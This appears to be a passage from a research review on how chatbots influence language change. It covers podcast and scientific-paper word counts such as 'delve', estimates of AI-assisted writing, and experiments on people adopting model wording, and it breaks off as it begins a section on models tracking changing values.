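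Users also supply new words. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity for a new word was about 695 at its first appearance in an article and 76 at its second, because the model could copy it. Perplexity at the second appearance was above 2,700 when the first was too far back for the model to take into account. That limit matters less now, since current Claude models can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the new word still has to come from the user or a document.

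Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public internet text, other datasets, text from other models and possibly user data from feedback or from people who have given permission. Users' messages could add recent and informal language, but text from other models could increase the lag.

Training data includes hardly any unscripted speech, where many changes in language begin. In Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer argue that models learn from written text and scripted dialogue but have minimal access to ordinary conversation, which makes up most of the language people produce. They compare this with the distorted picture that surviving texts give of the past. Cicero alone wrote 10% of the Latin that survives, and his work contains 70% of the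 surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". One startup has offered to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but Schneier and Palmer think that collecting such recordings on a large scale would cause serious privacy problems.

Their essay gives no figures for what models learn from, but the material Kim and colleagues searched shows how scarce everyday spoken dialogue is. It made up only 0.3% of their main collection of 12.8 million documents, even though they deliberately included it.

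Written slang seems to be less of a problem. The proprietary models defined 27% of colloquial neologisms and 37% of institutional ones, such as terms from government and business. But half of the colloquial words were blends or abbreviations, which give few clues to their meaning, and the gap was much smaller among words whose parts made the meaning clear. So the difficulty seems to come partly from how people form slang, and only partly from how often it appears in training text.

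These tests exclude words that people have so far only spoken, because researchers can date a word only from a record of its use. If teenagers say a word for a year before anyone writes it down, that year doesn't count toward the measured lag, and a model that learns only from text couldn't have learned the word before then.

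## Word use in speech and writing since ChatGPT

A language model can slow change in language only if people adopt the words it uses. Researchers have mostly tested this by tracking words that ChatGPT uses much more often than people do, such as "delve". If such a word suddenly becomes common just after millions of people start reading ChatGPT's answers, the chatbot is the likely cause.

### Unscripted podcasts

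When "delve" appears in an essay, the writer may have pasted it from a chatbot, which can't happen in a live conversation. Yakura and colleagues therefore searched podcasts for the words ChatGPT overuses. The 2026 version of their study starts with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept episodes with a real exchange between at least two speakers, then dropped any that sounded scripted. To identify the scripted ones, three people rated 399 episodes by listening for hesitations, repetitions and filler words, and a program trained on their ratings judged the rest with about 90% accuracy. The filtering left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

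To identify the overused words, they had three early GPT models polish about 18,000 scientific abstracts and compared the results with the originals. A word's GPT score is

ln(p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)) − ln(p_human / (1 − p_human)),

where p_human is the share of original abstracts that contain the word and p_GPT is the share of edited ones that do. A score of zero means that editing made no difference. "Delve" scored more than 4, so the odds of finding it in an abstract rose more than fiftyfold after editing. "Boast" and "meticulous" scored more than 2.5, a twelvefold rise.

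It was harder to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The team used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had closely tracked that of "delve" for the six years before the release. They chose from words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, and left out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since people might have dropped one of those to say "delve" instead. The resulting control is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with a few other words making up the rest. These words can be unrelated in meaning to "delve" because the method only requires their past use to match.

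The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below this comparison series, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
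| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise is clear in science and technology podcasts, where hosts and guests probably read the most chatbot text. It is borderline in business, weaker in education and the general sample, and absent in sports. The later fall below the comparison series is less certain than the averages suggest, because only the interval for the general sample excludes zero. Sports podcasts show a large drop without any earlier rise. Perhaps their speakers began to avoid a word they had never taken up, or the comparison series had become unreliable three years after ChatGPT's release.

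Two sets of placebo tests support the early rise. In the first, the team repeated the analysis for each of 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favored that word. None diverged from its comparison series as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely the two had matched before. In the second, the team pretended that OpenAI had released ChatGPT on an earlier date. For 28 such dates, all more than 18 months before the real release, the growth of the words with the highest GPT scores barely changed. It picked up only when the 18 months after the pretend date included the real release.

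Other words besides "delve" were affected. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 grew faster in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release. The change was clear for 13 of them, while only two of the 36 clearly slowed. On average, the growth of these 36 words sped up by about 7% a year, compared with about 3% for the top 10% and 1% for the whole vocabulary. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up after "delve" fell, but "underscore", another word ChatGPT overuses, became less common in these podcasts.

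Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer in speech. Among the 1% it avoided most, the average change was close to zero and well within the range expected by chance. This has some bearing on slowing. If people don't drop the words that chatbots leave out, a chatbot may not hold back a new word merely by failing to use it. It would have to get people to say the older word more often, which is closer to the effect the team did find. (The missing decline could also be too small to see, if "delve" replaced a little of "explore", a little of "examine" and so on.)

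### A comparison with synonyms

Anderson and colleagues ran a smaller, simpler test. They collected about 1,300 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, such as *Radiolab* and Lex Fridman's interviews. The episodes contained 22 million words in total, and half of each podcast's episodes came from before 2022 and half from after. They compared 20 words that earlier studies had linked to AI with 87 synonyms of such words. For "delve", for example, the synonyms included "explore", "investigate" and "probe".

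The AI-associated words became about 23% more frequent on average. Their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance, and roughly as many fell as rose. This baseline helps rule out the possibility that podcasters had simply started talking more about the things these words describe.

The results for single words are less certain. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant, including those for "boast" and "surpass". Use of "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from the larger study, but the counts were only about 31 before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The increase amounts to one extra "delve" in roughly 80 hours of conversation.

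The two studies' results also differ for some words, such as "crucial" and "groundbreaking", which rose in the larger study and fell in the smaller one. The mix of speakers may partly explain this, since Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the words from before 2022 but nearly a third of those from after it. Yakura and colleagues checked for a similar problem by removing the ten podcasts that used "delve" most, and the rise hardly changed.

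Anderson and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the increase. Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so models may have amplified a trend that began with people. "Align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. The researchers compare the changes to the spread of "dude" and "touch base", which caught on without chatbots. They say that determining whether ChatGPT was the cause would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text each one reads.

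The placebo dates answer part of this objection, because a steady trend from before 2022 wouldn't produce a sudden change at ChatGPT's release. It would be a coincidence if the use of so many words that ChatGPT overuses had sped up just then for some other reason. In an online experiment, Yakura and colleagues also found that people copy a chatbot's words in their own speech. ChatGPT therefore probably caused much of the increase in the use of these words in science and technology podcasts.

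### Scientific writing

The same words have spread much further in writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the scientific publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table lists some of these terms and the share of articles that contained each.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
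| enhance | 28.1% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| underscore | 0.8% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| thus | 58.6% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 52.8% |

Such excess vocabulary can also serve to estimate how many papers a chatbot has helped to write. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in a large biomedical archive contained the word "these". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 and found that only 33% should have. Let q be the observed share, p the expected share without chatbots, p_LLM the share among texts that a chatbot wrote or edited, and β the proportion of such texts. Then

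q = (1 − β)p + β·p_LLM, so β = (q − p) / (p_LLM − p).

Nobody knows p_LLM, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. The estimate improves when researchers count the abstracts that contain any of a large set of such words. Nearly every chatbot-edited text contains at least one of them, so p_LLM is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true value.

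With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that chatbots had a part in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025. They estimate 31% for abstracts from 2024. An earlier study of 15 million abstracts, summarized in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), put the minimum for that year at 13.5%. The earlier study used the simple gap between observed and expected shares, which always underestimates chatbot use.

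The effect is strongest where English is a second language. For full papers from 2025, the estimate is 85% in South Korea and 28% in the United Kingdom. Authors in countries where most people aren't native speakers used to use the marker words much less often than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often, so word use became more uniform by changing quickly.

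Sentences have changed as well as words. Scientific English has long been moving toward dense, noun-centered prose with fewer clauses, and language models seem to be speeding this up. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced part of this trend in 375,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Words had grown longer since 1950, and nouns, verbs and adjectives had taken up more of the text. Sentence structure had become simpler since about 2000. In another 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024, both changes accelerated sharply in 2024 in every major field of research.

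To check whether chatbots could be responsible, Lin and colleagues had several models polish 1,000 abstracts written by Chinese researchers in 2020. The models used longer words and simpler sentences, much like the abstracts published in 2024. Polishing changed abstracts by native English speakers in the same direction. Complex noun phrases (nouns with modifiers or clauses attached) became less common in 2024, so the extra density seems to come from word choice and leaner sentences.

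If chatbots caused this jump, they sped up a change that had been under way for decades, contrary to the slowing hypothesis. This may be because recent scientific prose already had these features and post-training made models use them more. A model whose vocabulary lags behind current usage can still push writers further along an existing trend.

### Other kinds of writing

Word use has changed less in news than in science. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a GPT-4.1 model the first halves of sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 endings, while the journalists had used it in 16. For each language, Juzek then took the 20 words the model overused most and counted them in later news. By 2023 and 2024, they had become 15.1% more common on average,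 while words the model and journalists used equally often had become 4.5% less common.

The overused words were similar even in unrelated languages. They included verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages. Chatbots could therefore lead speakers of different languages to favor the same ideas, a kind of homogenization that a study of English alone would miss. But the 20 words became less common in eight of the languages.

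Students have also adopted only some of the words associated with language models. According to *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), about 40% of these words became more common in students' reports, and more than half didn't change significantly. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122. Whole constructions can change too. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a rise in antithesis, which sets one idea against another, in papers on language technology.

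### Pasting and adopting

These counts can't show whether a writer adopted a word or pasted it from a chatbot. A researcher who picked up "underscore" from ChatGPT and one who let ChatGPT rewrite a paragraph may publish the same sentence. Geng and Trotta raised this problem in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), noting that people who use a chatbot for one task may carry its style into texts they write alone.

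The estimates of AI use have the same weakness. If scientists had started to write "these" more often on their own initiative, the formula would count their abstracts as the work of a chatbot. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) states the assumptions needed to infer AI use from an excess of certain words. Even the weaker claim that at least a certain share of abstracts depart from the earlier trend in wording requires some of these assumptions, including one about how that trend would have continued without chatbots.

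Most of the increase in words like "delve" in scientific writing probably comes from direct use of chatbots. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites a survey of 1,711 publishing academics in which the most common uses of generative AI included translation, proofreading and drafting. Holzwarth and colleagues cite another survey, from mid-2025, in which more than 70% of respondents used AI to help them write. Speech also changed far less than writing. The share of MDPI articles with "delve" grew tenfold between 2021 and 2024, while the word's use in science and technology podcasts rose by less than 50%. If scientists' own vocabulary had changed as much as their papers, their conversations should have changed more.

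Declines in word use support the same conclusion. "Thus" became less common in the MDPI articles, and *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) describes a continuing decline of "is" and "are" in scientific abstracts. In podcasts, words that ChatGPT avoids showed no such decline. We would expect this difference if chatbots are editing the papers directly, because an editing program removes words as easily as it adds them. People seem to adopt the words ChatGPT favors more readily than they drop the ones it avoids.

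However, pasting chatbot text into documents may be enough to slow language change. If most medical papers pass through a chatbot that writes "PCOS", journals could keep printing the old name after researchers have switched to "PMOS" in conversation. Readers would keep seeing the old name, and later models would learn from those papers. Authors who know the new name will presumably correct the draft, but few would notice an outdated grammatical construction.

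### Why "delve" declined

The use of "delve" rose and fell within about three years. It began to decline in scientific papers in 2024 and peaked in podcasts around the middle of that year. Newer models used the word less, and people began to treat it as a sign of AI. Both changes probably contributed to the decline, but they happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

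Yakura and colleagues measured how much revision by different GPT models changed the odds of "delve" appearing in a scientific abstract. GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, making the word slightly rarer. People who relied on newer models would therefore have seen "delve" less often.

Geng and Trotta argue that writers began avoiding words associated with ChatGPT before GPT-4o could have affected their papers. In March and April 2024, two studies named words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". These words became less frequent in new abstracts from April. OpenAI released GPT-4o only in May, and its effect on papers would have taken time to appear. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept becoming more frequent. Few readers would take such an ordinary word as evidence of AI,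 and the study that had named it had attracted less attention.

The timing supports the idea that people avoiding "delve" helped cause the initial drop, as does the finding that GPT-4o still used the word far more than human authors did. A switch to GPT-4o could have weakened the upward pressure on "delve", but wouldn't have pushed its use below the level expected without ChatGPT. GPT-5 might have done so later. But even people who copied GPT-5 exactly would say "delve" only about 30% less often than before. The best estimate for the general podcast sample is a 35% fall, though its interval is too wide for the comparison to settle much.

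Writers who avoid a word may not be changing their own vocabulary. Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four of the suspicious words when revising abstracts, and the words became rarer but didn't disappear. An author can give the same instruction, or delete "delve" from a draft, even if they don't use the word in speech.

Han separates the two causes by the point at which each acts. When a new model writes "delve" less, people encounter the word less often, which Han calls reweighting. A reputation for sounding like AI affects whether people choose to use the word, and a word may gain that reputation because models have made it so common.

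To test the effect of reputation, Han proposes comparing words that models favor equally but that differ in how widely people recognize them as typical of AI. The well-known words should level off or decline more often. "Delve" and "significant" fit this prediction, but they are hard to compare because "delve" was rare to begin with and "significant" was common. "Underscore" fits less well, since researchers identified it early as a typical ChatGPT word, yet the share of MDPI articles containing it almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 terms became less common over the same period, so most of the vocabulary associated with AI had not declined.

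### Writing to sound human

If people keep avoiding whatever sounds like AI, and models keep learning from what people write, human and AI writing could keep changing in response to each other. Mezeklieva simulated this with chains of participants. The first person in each chain edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human work. Each later participant edited the previous person's version with the same goal, on the premise that a language model had since learned that person's techniques.

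Participants always found ways to make the text seem more human. Their stated reasons for the edits showed no consistent trend across generations, although there were hints that later participants reacted against earlier edits. The texts' vocabulary became steadily less varied, but sentence complexity showed no comparable change. Errors increased slightly in the early generations.

Mezeklieva's participants simplified their language, although groups that want to set themselves apart often invent words, as teenagers do with slang. This was possibly because they worked one after another and couldn't agree on new words that the next person would understand. Texts may also become plainer whenever many people edit them in turn, whatever their aim. In real communities, where people talk to each other, avoidance might produce more new words than it did here. Even so, the experiment shows that resistance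 to AI doesn't necessarily preserve variety.

### How to test for slowing

The rise of "delve" shows that models can influence speech, but not that they slow language change. Few words were affected, and the main effect was a quick change in how often people used them. "Delve" spread because of a quirk of ChatGPT, not because the training text was out of date.

Studies of ChatGPT's overused words would miss a slowdown in language change even if there were one. To enter the podcast analysis, a word had to appear in an average of at least 20 episodes a month during the six years before ChatGPT's release, so a word coined in 2023 couldn't qualify. The rule makes sense for a study that needs a long record of past use, but it excludes new words, which matter most for detecting a slowdown.

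The same podcasts also show ordinary change. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became much rarer after 2022, while "GPU" and "Python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. Use of "Twitter" also fell as the company changed its name to X. GPT-3.5's training text ended in 2021, so it could only have included the old name. Use of the old name declined anyway, though people were also talking less about the platform, and nobody knows whether they would have switched to "X" sooner without chatbots.

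A proper test would start with a list of new words and names whose dates of introduction are known, including some from after the training cutoffs of widely used models. Researchers would measure how quickly the use of each one grew relative to the older alternative. They would then compare the rates in communities that use chatbots heavily with the rates in those that don't, and both with the rates for similar words before 2022. If models slow language change, new forms should spread more slowly among heavy users, and old ones should take longer to disappear. The difference between the communities should shrink once new models are trained on text that includes the new forms.

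The difference could be hard to see in any single word. With the illustrative rates used earlier for a frozen model (s = 0.5 and m = 0.1), a word that starts with 1% of speakers would reach about 7% after four years without the model and 5% with it. Growth varies much more than that from one new word to another, so researchers would probably need to track hundreds of them. They would also need recordings of unscripted speech, because in writing, a "PCOS" pasted from a model's output looks the same as one the author chose.

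## Experiments on people who talk or write with a model

Researchers can test whether people pick up words from a chatbot by deciding at random who reads which word and then listening to how they talk afterward. Counts of words in podcasts and papers can't be used to tell which words a particular speaker picked up from a chatbot.

### A picture game with synonyms

Yakura and colleagues ran such an experiment alongside their podcast study and registered their plan in advance. 496 people each played 12 rounds of a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant saw six images, read the chatbot's description of one and picked the image that fit. They then described that image aloud.

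The chatbot's descriptions contained ordinary words with close synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", or "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant saw words from nine such pairs. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different sets of words, so the chatbot always wrote "mug" to some and "cup" to others.

After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Then they described new images aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time, compared with 61% and 17% during the game. When they had to choose one of the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 people (3%) noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice, and most of them attributed it to regional or personal style.

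A short chat can therefore change the words people say a few minutes later, usually without their noticing. Yakura and colleagues consider this effect about as large as the one earlier studies found when people talk to each other.

But the experiment was a single session with native English speakers, and the delay was only a few minutes. The final descriptions were also the same kind of task as the game, so some participants may have thought of "mug" as the word for this game and gone back to "cup" at home. Everyone already knew both words, and neither was replacing the other, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot can make people give up a new word for an old one.

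It does give a rough idea of the strength of the pull while it lasts. No group played without hearing either word, but suppose that people would then have used each one about 40% of the time, halfway between 58% and 23%. The chatbot used each of its words four times and cut the use of the synonym from 40% to 23%, or by about 13% per encounter. In the earlier example of a frozen model that people consult about their health, a permanent effect of 1% per encounter was enough to stop a change as slow as "spilled". So more than nine-tenths of the effect could fade and the rest could still matter. Nobody has measured how much of it is left after a month. (Participants also said many of the words aloud during the game, which may have strengthened the effect.)

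### Essays written with a model's suggestions

Most other experiments have tested whether people who write with a model end up writing alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. The writers worked without help, with GPT-3 (a base model, meaning one without post-training) or with InstructGPT (which was post-trained using human feedback). With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, and the model supplied about a third of the text.

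Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 without help, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase came from the text InstructGPT contributed. The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive than when they wrote alone, although Padmakumar and He warn that this could change with repeated use.

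Both models were trained on old text. If that were enough to make writers sound alike, GPT-3 should have had a similar effect. The extra similarity therefore probably came from post-training.

The effect can be larger when writers start further from the model's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food, and Christmas for a festival.

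With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 83.5% of the time, down from 90.6%. For the emails, which gave writers little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. The suggestions moved Indian writers toward the usual American style more than they moved Americans toward the Indian one, though both shifts were small. For example, Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one essay written with suggestions ended in "happiness and warmth".

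Newer models can also make people's writing unlike what people write themselves. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models, then mapped the essays with a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, in much the same direction, into an area that contained no human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

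They also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

This convergence depends partly on how people use the models. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) compared 247 people who wrote essays with no AI, one general assistant, or two assistants with different roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays, but the pair preserved more variety in the writers' ideas than the single assistant. Adding a second assistant with a different role can therefore reduce the loss of variety, even if neither model is trained on newer text.

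*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers on human-computer interaction, describes the support from controlled experiments as partial. It also mentions an experiment in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

### Why similar writing doesn't show slower change

Greater similarity can come with slower or faster change. If ten medical writers are split evenly between the older name "PCOS" and the newer "PMOS", a model can make them uniform by leading them all to "PCOS", which would reverse the change, or to "PMOS", which would complete it.

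The essay experiments compare people who write with a model and people who write without one at about the same time. They don't track a linguistic form as it spreads, so they can't show whether models slow its spread. Their results look more like rapid change. The Indian participants moved toward another style within a single sitting, and the edited student essays moved away from everything the students had written.

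Writing with a model could still slow language change indirectly. Sourati argues that systems shared around the world may prevent variation from emerging. Language change needs new variants for people to take up, so if people coined fewer words when they wrote with a model, fewer changes would begin. These experiments didn't count new words. They also don't show that vocabulary generally shrinks. Essays written with InstructGPT repeated more phrases, but Agarwal's Indian participants used a wider range of words with suggestions than without.

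### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

An experiment in which one form replaces another is a better starting point for testing whether models slow change. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how groups give up a convention, a shared practice that people follow because others do, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't.

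Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a new name whatever their partners did. These committed sources made up between 15% and 35% of each group. By the end, only about 6% of the other participants were using the new name in groups with less than 25% confederates, compared with 72% to 100% in groups with 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between the new name failing and catching on.

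Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember about their last 12 encounters and choose the name that would have matched their partners' names most often. A small minority rarely accounts for enough of anyone's remembered encounters to make them switch. If the minority is larger, a few people switch, their partners then meet the new name more often, and more people switch as a result. In a very large group, the tipping point in this model is 24.3%. It rises if people remember more encounters, so it isn't always about 25%.

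In this experiment, the committed participants promoted a new name, whereas a frozen chatbot would keep using the old one. At first the chatbot would make little difference, because nearly everyone still uses the old name. In a simplified version of Centola's model, with a very large group and a memory of 12 encounters, committed supporters of a new name have to account for about 24% of all encounters for it to replace the old one. They need about 25.5% if a chatbot that always uses the old name accounts for another 10%, and about 28.5% if it accounts for 25%.

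The chatbot matters more in the middle of a change. Without any committed participants, a new name has to reach half of the people before it can spread further on its own. If the chatbot accounts for 10% of encounters, the new name has to reach 59%. Once everyone has switched, the chatbot becomes the committed minority, and it can bring the old name back if it accounts for more than about 24% of encounters. For someone who encounters the name a hundred times a year from other people, that share would take about 32 encounters with chatbots. That may be plausible for a patient who keeps asking about her symptoms, but probably not for her doctor.

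These percentages are not a forecast for "PMOS". Participants lost money whenever they chose different names, whereas a doctor who says "PMOS" still understands a patient who says "PCOS". That makes it easier for a new name to spread gradually outside the experiment, but also for an old one to linger. The experiment's names were only a few minutes old. When Centola and colleagues added a preference for the old convention to their model, the tipping point rose only slightly, but they didn't test this with people. The confederates were people, and their partners had no reason to think otherwise. Whether a chatbot has the same influence depends on how people and chatbots adjust to each other.

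### Groups that include language models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this adjustment in pairs. Partners took turns describing tangrams, which are odd figures made of simple shapes, and picking the figure the other had described. In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds with either another person or GPT-5. Each figure came up five times, so partners could settle on a name for it.

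Pairs of people started with descriptions of about 20 words for each figure and ended with about six, often a comparison such as "the ice skater". By the last ten rounds, they picked the right figure 93% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5 did better, at 99%, but kept writing descriptions of more than 50 words, with many references to triangles and angles. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 were right only about 70% of the time. They also repeated fewer words from one description of a figure to the next, with an overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.43 for pairs of people.

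People in the mixed pairs often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then didn't use. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to keep its descriptions short and use comparisons. This helped a little, but mixed pairs still agreed less than pairs of people did. So a model can keep to its own way of describing things even within a conversation, where it can read everything its partner has written. But people didn't simply adopt the model's way. They seem to copy a familiar synonym much more readily than a whole style of description, and replacing "PMOS" with "PCOS" is more like swapping a synonym.

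The study that comes closest to testing for slowing put people and models in the same group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 24 in which random pairs described one tangram for 40 rounds. Partners earned more when their sentences were more similar. Chen and colleagues varied how many of the 24 were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, and measured how similar each group's final descriptions were. The all-human group scored 0.695.

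| Share of models in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

The group agreed on the kind of description people use, such as "a sitting rabbit", when it included three models, and on a list of triangles and squares when it included 18. With numbers of models in between, people moved toward the models' wording more than the models moved toward theirs, but the group didn't fully settle on either kind of description.

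Chen and colleagues also tested something more like a frozen model. In one group, a third of the members were copies of a model instructed to keep their own wording as stable as possible. The final descriptions were 9.6% less similar than with the same proportion of ordinary models, and the models had more influence on the ideas behind the descriptions. After forty rounds, people still had not come to agree with these models. This is perhaps the nearest thing to laboratory evidence of slowing, and it came with more variety in the group, not homogenization.

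But the group was choosing its first description, so there was no older convention for the models to preserve. The experiment also can't show whether the group would eventually have agreed. Each condition apparently had only one group, since there were 24 people in the all-human condition and six in the one with 75% models. A few unusually stubborn people in one group could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the models. Centola's groups differed a good deal even with similar numbers of confederates.

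Participants in Chen's experiment knew that some partners might be AI. When asked afterward about nine of their encounters, they were almost half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought a model had written. The gap reversed in the group with 75% models, but that result comes from six people. If people discount words they think come from a machine, a chatbot would need to take part in more than 24% of encounters to bring back an old name. In the synonym game, however, people knew they were talking to a chatbot and still copied its ordinary words. Suspicion may do more to stop people from adopting an odd description than an ordinary word like "mug".

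### An experiment that could detect slowing

Han describes the existing studies as preliminary support for some of the links between a model's output and a change in language. None of the experiments above directly tests whether models slow such change. A direct test would let a new form compete with an established one in several groups, with some groups chosen at random to share a model trained only on text that uses the old form.

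Like Centola and colleagues, researchers could start with groups in which any two people can be paired, and let each group settle on a name for an object. They would then give a new name a small advantage, for example by paying slightly more when both partners use it, and have a few participants start using it. The advantage has to be large enough for the new name to replace the old one without a model, because otherwise there would be no change for the model to slow.

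Between some rounds, participants would ask a chatbot for help with a related task in which the object comes up. Researchers would assign each group to one of four conditions.

| Chatbot | What the slowing hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|
| None | The new name spreads at its normal pace |
| Always uses the old name | It spreads more slowly and may stall |
| Matches the group's usage ten rounds earlier | It spreads more slowly but still wins |
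| Always uses the new name | It spreads faster |

The last condition would show whether an effect depends on the old name or comes from using any chatbot, which might distract people. Participants would have to talk to each other without the chatbot's help, to rule out pasted text. The main result would be the number of rounds the new name takes to spread from 10% to 50% of people, and then to 90%. Researchers should report variety separately.

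Such an experiment would need many groups, because people in the same group influence each other and each group provides only one measurement of speed. Suppose that the new name normally takes 20 rounds to reach half of the people in a group, with a standard deviation of five rounds between groups, and that the old-name chatbot delays this by five rounds. Researchers would need about 17 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the delay. With 24 people in each group and four conditions, the experiment would need 1,632 participants, more than eight times as many as Centola and colleagues recruited.

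A cheaper study could measure how long a chatbot's influence on one person lasts. Researchers could teach people a new name for a familiar object and have them use it for a week. A chatbot would then use the old name with a randomly chosen half of them and the new name with the rest. The researchers would record how people in both groups describe the object a day, a week and a month later, to see how many went back to the old name and how many of them kept using it. Repeating the chats at different intervals would let researchers estimate m, the yearly pull in the equations for a frozen model.

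## How well models track changing values

A chatbot with an up-to-date vocabulary could still describe people's views on religion, abortion or authority in Brazil or Japan as they were ten years ago. This lag is easier to date than a lag in word choice because researchers have spent decades asking people in many countries the same questions about their values.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world in seven waves since 1981. The paper used the last four waves, from about 1999 to 2023, and 40 countries that took part in the latest wave and at least two of the previous three.

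### A map of values

Researchers often summarize a country's answers as a position on a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries are nearer the traditional end if people consider God important in their lives, take pride in their nation, reject abortion and want children to learn obedience. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Near the survival end, people put economic and physical security first. Near the self-expression end, they are more likely to trust strangers, accept homosexuality, sign petitions and want a say in government.

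Daryani and colleagues asked each model to estimate the share of a country's adults who would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions. They repeated every question ten times, averaged the estimates and plotted them on the same map as the real answers. Some prompts named only the country, others named the country and a survey year, and one set named neither.

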